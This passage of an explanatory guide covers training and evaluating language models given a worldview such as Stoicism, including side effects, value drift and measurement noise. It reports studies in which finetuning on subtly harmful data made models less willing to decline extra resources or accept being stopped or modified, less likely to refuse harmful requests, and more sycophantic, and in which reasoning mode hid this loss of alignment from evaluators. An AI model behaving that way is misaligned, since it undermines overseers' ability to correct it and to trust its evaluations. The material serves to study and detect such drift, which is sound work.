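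The trainer should also train the Stoic model twice with different random seeds, because disagreement between siblings means little unless it is larger than disagreement between two runs of the same training. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose chance agreement is 50 per cent on a set of forced-choice questions. If the two Stoic runs agree on 85 per cent of them, κ is 0.70. If a Stoic and an Epicurean model agree on 45 per cent, κ is −0.10, so these two models differ much more than the two Stoic runs do.

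*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) used kappa to measure how often prompted political personas agreed when labelling harmful content, beyond what chance would produce. Personas with similar politics agreed more than personas with different politics, and the gap was larger in larger models such as Llama 3.1 70B. Small sibling models may therefore overlap partly because of their size.

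### Attributing answers without seeing the source

For the open questions, blind judges (again two models, with an expert checking a sample) should read answers from all the siblings in random order and choose a school for each. The options should include "none or can't tell" so that the judges don't have to assign vague advice to a school.

As in the earlier tests, another model should first rewrite the answers in plain modern English. Here it should also remove school names, Greek terms and quotations, but keep every recommendation and reason. Otherwise judges may recognise a school by its style. *ParliaBench* (2025), for example, trained models on British parliamentary speeches and found that its measure of party alignment could distinguish the parties. It also reports that the models learned party-specific language when the data contained clear stylistic signals, so a high alignment score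 may not mean that a model has learned the party's policies.

Rewriting can introduce errors. If the original answer is only that the engineer should stand for the council, the rewriting model might add that service is a duty, which would make the answer more Stoic. The trainer should compare about 30 rewritten answers with the originals and reject the rewriting prompt if the rewriting added or removed reasons.

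Even expert judges can misattribute answers when a model imitates someone convincingly. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), researchers finetuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions, then showed readers his answer alongside four from the model. Experts on his work picked out the real answer 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance and the 80 per cent the researchers had expected.

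The judges should therefore first try to identify the school behind each of a set of answers that knowledgeable people wrote for each school and the same model then rewrote. If they identify only 80 per cent of the genuine Stoic answers, a trained model can't reasonably be expected to score much higher.

A confusion matrix then shows how the judges classified the answers. Each row covers 100 answers from one sibling, and each column is the school the judges chose. The numbers below are **invented for illustration**.

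| Model trained as | Stoic | Epicurean | Cynic | Aristotelian | Self-help | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoic | 52 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 24 | 6 |
| Epicurean | 8 | 61 | 2 | 5 | 18 | 6 |
| Cynic | 31 | 4 | 48 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Aristotelian | 12 | 5 | 1 | 64 | 11 | 7 |
| Self-help | 10 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 72 | 5 |

The judges called 52 of the Stoic model's 100 answers Stoic, about three times what they would get by picking one of the six options at random. The main problem is the 24 answers they attributed to self-help. The trainer should read those answers and write more pairs on the doctrines they get wrong, such as the purpose of controlling one's emotions. The judges attributed only three answers to Cynicism, so more pairs about wealth would probably help less.

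The judges called 113 answers Stoic, but only 52 of them (46 per cent) came from the Stoic model, and 31 came from the Cynic model. Either the Cynic model has learned too little Cynicism or the judges don't recognise it. The trainer can find out which by checking how the judges label the genuine Cynic answers. Until then, the low number of answers from the Stoic model labelled Cynic is weak evidence that the model has learned the difference.

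The original model with a detailed Stoic prompt should get its own row. If judges call 70 of its answers Stoic, the trained model's 52 is a poor result, though far above chance.

### What the low scores on social duty imply

In *StoicLLM*, every version scored poorly on duty to the human community. That criterion contributes at most 5 of the rubric's 40 points, so a model that got 1 on it and full marks on everything else would still score 36. It would matter much more in a test that separates Stoicism from its close neighbours, because the engineer's question about the council is one of the clearest ways to tell a Stoic from an Epicurean.

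Acceptance of fate scored second-lowest in all 16 versions that Khan and colleagues tested. The models therefore did worst on two doctrines that separate Stoics from Epicureans, who rejected the Stoic doctrine of fate and advised a private life. Qwen did best on rational self-governance, which a self-help author could also satisfy by telling readers to focus on what they can control.

The sample answers about screen time fit the same pattern. The answer from a Llama model trained with ORPO on 100 examples describes setting boundaries to leave time for whatever brings joy and fulfilment. A blind judge would probably attribute that advice to self-help. The answer from the Qwen model trained with AlphaPO on 300 examples is much closer to Stoicism, because it suggests considering whether an activity contributes to virtue and helping a neighbour.

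The correlations between criteria also suggest that social duty needs its own score. The other seven criteria correlated with one another at between 0.57 and 0.82, while social duty correlated with them at only 0.23 to 0.40. Nearly all the social-duty scores were low, which leaves little variation to correlate and may explain some of this difference. But high scores on the other criteria clearly don't guarantee a high score on social duty.

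None of this shows that the models are Epicurean, because the rubric also gives low marks to answers that merely leave out social duty. If the same models tell the engineer to stand for the council, the low scores came mostly from the questions and the rubric. If they tell her to protect her peace and stay at home, they have learned a neighbour's view of public life, and the next dataset needs pairs that contrast the two views. If they list the advantages of each choice and leave the decision to her, training hasn't replaced the assistant's habit of staying neutral on this subject.

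## Checking side effects and what later training undoes

A model that has learned Stoicism well may also express different political opinions or refuse fewer dangerous requests than before, and questions about Stoicism would not reveal these changes. Later training, for example to improve the model's coding, can also weaken the Stoic viewpoint. The trainer therefore has to test for side effects as well as Stoicism, and repeat both sets of tests after every later round of training.

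### How far a viewpoint spreads

Training on one political topic can change a model's answers on others. Chen, He and colleagues showed this early on in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), using Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. They trained each model on up to about 1,000 questions on a single topic, with answers that all leaned left or all leaned right, and removed any question that touched on the five other topics they tested. GPT-4 labelled the models' answers on all six topics as left, neutral or right. On most topics, the answers moved in the direction of the training. After training on right-leaning answers about race, for example, GPT-3.5 also leaned strongly right on science. Llama still shifted when the researchers mixed a thousand slanted answers into 52,000 general instructions.

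These shifts may be exaggerated, because the test prompt asked for an answer that reflected a distinct political ideology. GPT-4 also wrote the training answers that it later helped to grade. But the models shifted in the same direction on the Political Compass, which has its own scoring formula, so GPT-4's dual role as writer and grader can't explain the whole result.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether less partisan material has the same effect. They compiled 200 economics questions, such as what the best tax base is, with right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers in dry academic prose. Their main model was GPT-4.1, which is not open-weight, so they trained it through OpenAI's finetuning service.

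They measured two properties. The first, breadth, is the range of untrained subjects on which the model's answers shift. A model judge scores each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the shift on a prompt is:

Δ = (average score after finetuning) − (average score before)

The researchers averaged Δ over the prompts on each of ten subjects and counted a subject as affected if its average differed significantly from zero. By this measure, both the left-leaning and the right-leaning data affected all ten.

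The second property, amplification, is how much further finetuning moves the model than prompting does. For the prompted version, they put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt and told it to keep the same values on every topic. Amplification is the finetuned model's shift minus the prompted model's shift. These are the shifts on four of the subjects, with the average for all ten:

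| Subject | Right-leaning data, finetuned | Right-leaning data, prompted | Left-leaning data, finetuned | Left-leaning data, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.31 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Environment | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Health and medicine | −0.18 | +0.02 | +0.24 | +0.19 |
| Cultural taste | −0.11 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.15 |
| Average of ten | −0.21 | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.15 |

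Graham and colleagues recommend prompting as an inexpensive way to preview which direction finetuning will move a model. This works for the left-leaning data, where the prompt reproduced about three-quarters of the shift. For the right-leaning data, the prompt barely moved the average and moved criminal justice in the wrong direction. GPT-4.1 already leans left, and a few examples may not be enough to overcome that.

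The style of the data also mattered. When asked for its views on groups and issues such as immigrants or gay marriage, the model trained on right-leaning academic prose gave answers that a judge called extreme 28 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. When the researchers rewrote the same training answers in an ordinary chatbot's tone, the rate was 2 per cent.

The evidence from an open-weight model, Gemma 3 12B, is weaker. On the same kind of test, Gemma moved 0.09 to the left after the left-leaning training and 0.04 to the right after the right-leaning training, but it also moved 0.06 to the right after the balanced training, so the right-leaning slant can't explain the rightward shift. A forced-choice test without a judge gave clearer results. Gemma picked the left-leaning option 39 per cent of the time before training, 32 per cent after the balanced data, 21 per cent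 after the right-leaning data and 46 per cent after the left-leaning data. The spread appears in Gemma as well as GPT-4.1, but its size depends heavily on the test.

Some of what looks like ideology spreading to other subjects may be a change of tone. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on accurate food-safety advice written in the style of a wellness magazine. A judge then rated its answers as more credulous on subjects from history to fashion, but also on control questions about hobbies and games. In the economics experiments, scores on the control questions barely changed.

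### Whether distance weakens the spread

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that political shifts got smaller with distance from the training subject. The economics results don't contradict this, because they measure breadth, which counts any shift that differs from zero, however small. Even the balanced economics data affected all ten subjects, though it moved cultural taste by only 0.02.

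The economics results also show some weakening, since the right-leaning model moved almost three times as far on criminal justice as on cultural taste. But it moved at least as far on criminal justice as on new questions about economics, where the shift was 0.26. People's opinions on crime and taxation tend to go together, and a model can learn that from pretraining. How different a subject is from the training topic is therefore a poor guide to whether a viewpoint will spread to it.

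The same study trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the models' attitudes on directly related questions, but not their attitudes on loosely related ones or their behaviour in other tasks. The animal welfare documents, by contrast, increased compassion towards humans. This may be because many of them also described the values of AI assistants, while the factory farming documents implanted facts.

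### When spread is a fault

A model trained to hold a worldview such as Stoicism should apply it to topics that the training left out, such as fame. But its opinions shouldn't change on topics where the specification gives no reason for a change. Stoicism has no position on modern income tax, so if a Stoic model's opinions about tax have changed, it has learned something else from the data.

Training a persona into a model may also bring in the opinions of a stock character. In one experiment, Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer 150 questions about music as a snobbish lover of classical music. The model then moved 0.19 to the right on personal relationships and 0.08 to the left on the environment. No political doctrine explains that combination, and the researchers attribute it to the professorial persona. A Stoic dataset written in the voice of an elderly Roman could add unwanted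 opinions in the same way.

To find side effects, the trainer can list subjects the specification doesn't cover, such as tax, immigration and vaccines, and ask the model about them before and after training.

Mixing in general data reduces the spread. When the researchers added one generic assistant example for every economics example, the average leftward shift fell by half, and the rightward shift remained significant on only two of the ten subjects. The general data might also weaken the viewpoint where the trainer wants it, so the discriminating questions need repeating too.

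### What later training did to animal compassion

Accounts of whether an instilled value lasts can differ even within one paper. Brazilek and Tidmarsh list among their contributions that the compassion their documents produced survives later finetuning, but their abstract says that the documents' advantage disappears. They gave both of their models, one trained on documents and the other on question-and-answer pairs, further training on general instructions that had nothing to do with animals. These are the scores on their animal-welfare test:

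| | Trained on documents | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before later training | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| After 2,500 general examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| After 5,000 general examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

After 2,500 examples, the document model was still significantly ahead, but only because it had started so much higher. After 5,000, the difference was no longer significant. The paper concludes that training on documents is more robust, even though the document model lost 29 points over the first 2,500 examples and the other model lost none.

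The advantage of one format over the other faded within 5,000 examples, but the table can't show whether either model kept any of its added compassion. That would require a comparison with a model that had no animal training and went through the same 5,000 examples. In a different experiment, models trained on animal documents were still more compassionate towards humans than models trained on documents about urban density after a moderate amount of later instruction training, which is better evidence that some effect of the animal content lasted.

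Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained models that were already assistants, and they suggest that the order of training may explain why other researchers found more durable effects. It can't be the whole explanation, because later supervised training also greatly reduced compassion when they started from a base model to test documents that linked compassion to AI.

### Helpfulness training and code training

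The content of the later training may matter as well as the amount. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, took a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on 3,000 animal-compassion documents and gave copies of it either general helpfulness training or coding training. They ran supervised finetuning on 5,000 examples of each kind, with the same settings, and GRPO on 1,500 prompts of each kind. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns to favour those that a reward model scores above the group's average.

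All five versions then answered the same 30 English questions about animals:

| Later training | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Helpfulness, supervised | 35.7% |
| Code, supervised | 65.2% |
| Helpfulness, reinforcement learning | 15.4% |
| Code, reinforcement learning | 30.3% |

Helpfulness training damaged the value more than coding training did, under both supervised training and reinforcement learning. The supervised coding model didn't differ significantly from the starting model, which supports the claim that this kind of training preserves the value. But reinforcement learning on code halved the score, so coding data doesn't preserve a value under every method.

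Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training interferes with compassion because both draw on the same parts of the model, while coding uses others, but they didn't look inside the model to check. A simpler possibility is that the helpfulness data made the model worse at answering questions in general. The data has known quality problems, and the model's score fell from 56 to 22 per cent on control questions, which test whether it limits moral concern to beings that could plausibly be sentient. Giving the same later training to a model that never saw the animal documents would help distinguish a loss of compassion from a loss of general ability.

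The design also lacks a third subject, such as mathematics, to show whether coding is unusually safe or helpfulness unusually harmful. The two reinforcement learning runs used different reward models, which could explain some of the difference between their results.

The result for broader moral reasoning is less reliable. On 67 English questions about moral uncertainty, the supervised coding model beat the helpfulness model by 25.5 points. In a second run, with 67 English questions plus Malay and Hindi ones, its lead in English was only 2.8 points and not significant. The paper says the gap disappeared mainly because of weak Hindi answers, but that can't explain why it nearly vanished in English. The compassion gap was more consistent, at 32 points in English and 26 in other languages.

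The two compassion papers' results on reinforcement learning also conflict. In the earlier paper, supervised training greatly reduced compassion and reinforcement learning did not, but in the later one reinforcement learning did more damage. The training method alone is evidently not enough to predict how a value will change.

For a Stoic model, the simplest precaution is to teach the viewpoint last, after general training. If the model needs more training afterwards, the trainer can mix in some of the original Stoic examples. Seawell and colleagues proposed this replay but did not test it. The trainer should save a copy of the model before each stage and repeat the discriminating questions after it. If the Stoic model's score on those questions falls from 80 to 60 per cent, and a Stoic-prompted copy of the original model falls just as far after the same later training, the cause is probably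 a general loss of ability.

### Telling drift from noise

A score can change even when the model hasn't, because models answer differently each time and judges make mistakes. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) built a test with a stated precision for detecting changes ("drift") in a model's stable tendencies to behave in some way ("dispositions").

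The test has 30 questions on whether a model seeks more resources or influence than its task requires and 30 on whether it accepts being stopped or modified, each in six wordings. It also includes 35 harmful requests. Another model sorts the replies into categories, and drift is the change in the percentage of replies that count as aligned. Kaplan calibrated the test on two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

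1. Each version of a model answered everything twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On the first group of questions, 2 of 40 versions appeared to have changed significantly, which is what chance would produce.

2. The models then received known doses of a harmful influence. Each training set had the same 6,000 medical questions, but the share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. The comparison model learned only correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of finetuning.

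3. From the size of the noise, Kaplan calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80 per cent of the time:

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

4. When a comparison found no drift, Kaplan reported how large a drift could still have gone unnoticed.

If a Stoic test has 30 questions and a standard error of 3 points, the smallest drift it can reliably detect is about 8.4 points. Halving that threshold takes four times as many questions, and rewordings of the same question don't count as new ones. A better classifier would help less, because the classifier caused only 2 to 16 per cent of the noise in these experiments and the models' own variability caused most of the rest.

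Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and switching this off changed the results dramatically. The table gives the drift on the questions about seeking resources, in percentage points:

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75 per cent harmful answers looked as well aligned as the one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same weights gave far fewer aligned answers. In a separate run with the same share of harmful answers, as few as 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the loss of alignment. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so there was no bad plan hidden in it. One explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed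 how the model answers without it.

If that is right, the same thing could happen to a viewpoint the trainer wants. A reasoning model trained on plain Stoic answers might give Stoic advice with reasoning off and the usual assistant's advice with it on. Nobody tested this here, but it is easy to check by asking every question with reasoning on and again with it off.

Side effects, like doctrines, need separate scores because an overall score can hide a large change in one of them. In a preliminary run, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for declining extra resources fell by about 18 points.

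A trainer can calibrate a Stoic test in the same way, by training copies of the model on the same questions with 0, 50 and 100 per cent Stoic answers and ordinary answers for the rest. If the score doesn't rise with the share of Stoic answers, the problem may be in the test or the training, and reading the answers should show which. The method can't detect changes that its questions don't cover, and a model that recognises a test might behave differently outside it. Kaplan's questions did look like tests, but the ones that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the others.

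### A before-and-after checklist

The trainer should run these checks on the original model, the trained model and a control finetuned on ordinary answers to the same prompts. Some training methods can change a model's persona even when the training material is harmless, as Vennemeyer and colleagues found with mathematics.

- General capability: use a standard mathematics test, some factual questions and the instruction-following requests from earlier. An unchanged score doesn't rule out other side effects. In the experiments by Graham and colleagues, all but one of the finetuned models stayed within a point of GPT-4.1's 94.6 per cent on school mathematics, including those whose politics had moved. The exception, trained on false food advice, lost 16 points.

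- Refusals: test clearly harmful requests, along with harmless ones that sound dangerous, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything. Kaplan found that training on correct medical advice alone reduced Llama's refusals by 19 points and Qwen's by 31 with reasoning off. With only 35 requests, the test could reliably detect changes of no less than 11 to 23 points. Detecting a fall from 90 to 80 per cent takes about 200 independent requests per version.

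- Agreement with users: include users who are wrong about something dangerous, as well as the challenges to correct answers that Zhao and colleagues used to measure sycophancy. On a scale from 0 (accepts a delusion) to 1 (fully pushes back), GPT-4.1 scored 0.74. It fell to 0.58 after learning accurate food advice in a wellness magazine's tone. A Stoic model needs a question from someone who plans to stop taking insulin and accept whatever fate brings. It should tell him to keep taking it, since Stoics think health is worth protecting.

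- Factual accuracy: concentrate on subjects where the viewpoint makes claims about the world. For Stoicism that mainly means providence, so the trainer should ask what causes cancer, earthquakes and runs of bad luck. The model can explain the Stoic belief when someone asks for it, but it shouldn't offer providence in place of a medical or scientific cause. Half the questions should leave out any mention of philosophy.

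- Disclosure: tell users what viewpoint the model has, who chose it and which side effects the tests found. Brazilek and Tidmarsh call for norms of disclosure because the methods that instil good values can also instil bad ones. The model should also answer truthfully when a user asks whether it has a particular outlook. A recipe like Open Character Training, which tells the teacher to express its traits without mentioning them, may teach the opposite, so the data should include some examples in which a user sincerely asks and the model tells them.
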